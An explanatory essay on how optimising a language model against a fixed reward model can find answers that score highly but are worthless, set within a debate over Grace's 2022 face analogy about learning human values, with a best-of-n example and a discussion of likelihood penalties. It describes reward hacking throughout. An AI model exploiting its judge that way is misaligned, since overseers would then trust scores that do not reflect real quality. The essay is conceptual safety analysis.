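In reinforcement learning, a second network, the reward model, may score a language model's answers, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. The reward model's weights stay fixed, but ordinary training of the language model becomes a gradient search for inputs that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the answers are good.

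People disagree about how worrying this is. One version of the debate followed *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay that listed gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI that learned them with a small error would pursue something terrible. Grace compared values to faces. A face without a nose is badly wrong, yet image generators learn to draw faces with noses, so complicated human concepts may be easier to learn than people once feared.

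Critics of the comparison replied that an image generator's task is easier because it only has to produce typical faces, while an AI that plans has to search for the plan with the highest score. They argued that the right analogy is an image that maximises a classifier's "face" score, and early attempts at such images looked grotesque. A network can be almost perfectly accurate on typical cases and still be very wrong about the highest-scoring one.

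Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one answer in a thousand, which is worthless but gets an enormous score. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will choose a bad one about 1% of the time, and one that picks from 10,000 will almost always do so. More optimisation makes the result worse, although the reward model hasn't changed and a test on a few typical answers would probably have found nothing wrong. Testing a network with random weight perturbations can miss rare harmful changes in the same way.

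Grace's defenders answered that modern systems don't have to search this way. An image generator can combine a model of what realistic images look like with a classifier that steers it towards the requested subject. The result scores well and still looks like a photograph, because the generator stays close to realistic images. A planner could similarly propose plans that resemble sensible ones and choose among those. If so, the judge only needs to be right about the cases it is given, and requiring it to withstand an arbitrarily strong adversary is too strict.

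This is a good reply for tasks where a typical good answer is enough, but staying close to typical examples also limits how much a system can improve on them. The defenders conceded part of this, since turning up the steering in such planners produces plans that score higher but are less and less realistic. The critics hold that the whole point of a very capable AI is to find plans unlike any that people have tried, and that its judge has had the least training on such plans.

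Developers of language models commonly add a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers become less likely under the original model. This restricts the search to answers the reward model can probably score accurately. The penalty acts as a perturbation budget on the model's behaviour, though not on its weights. A small weight change can incur little penalty on ordinary questions and still alter the answers to questions absent from training.
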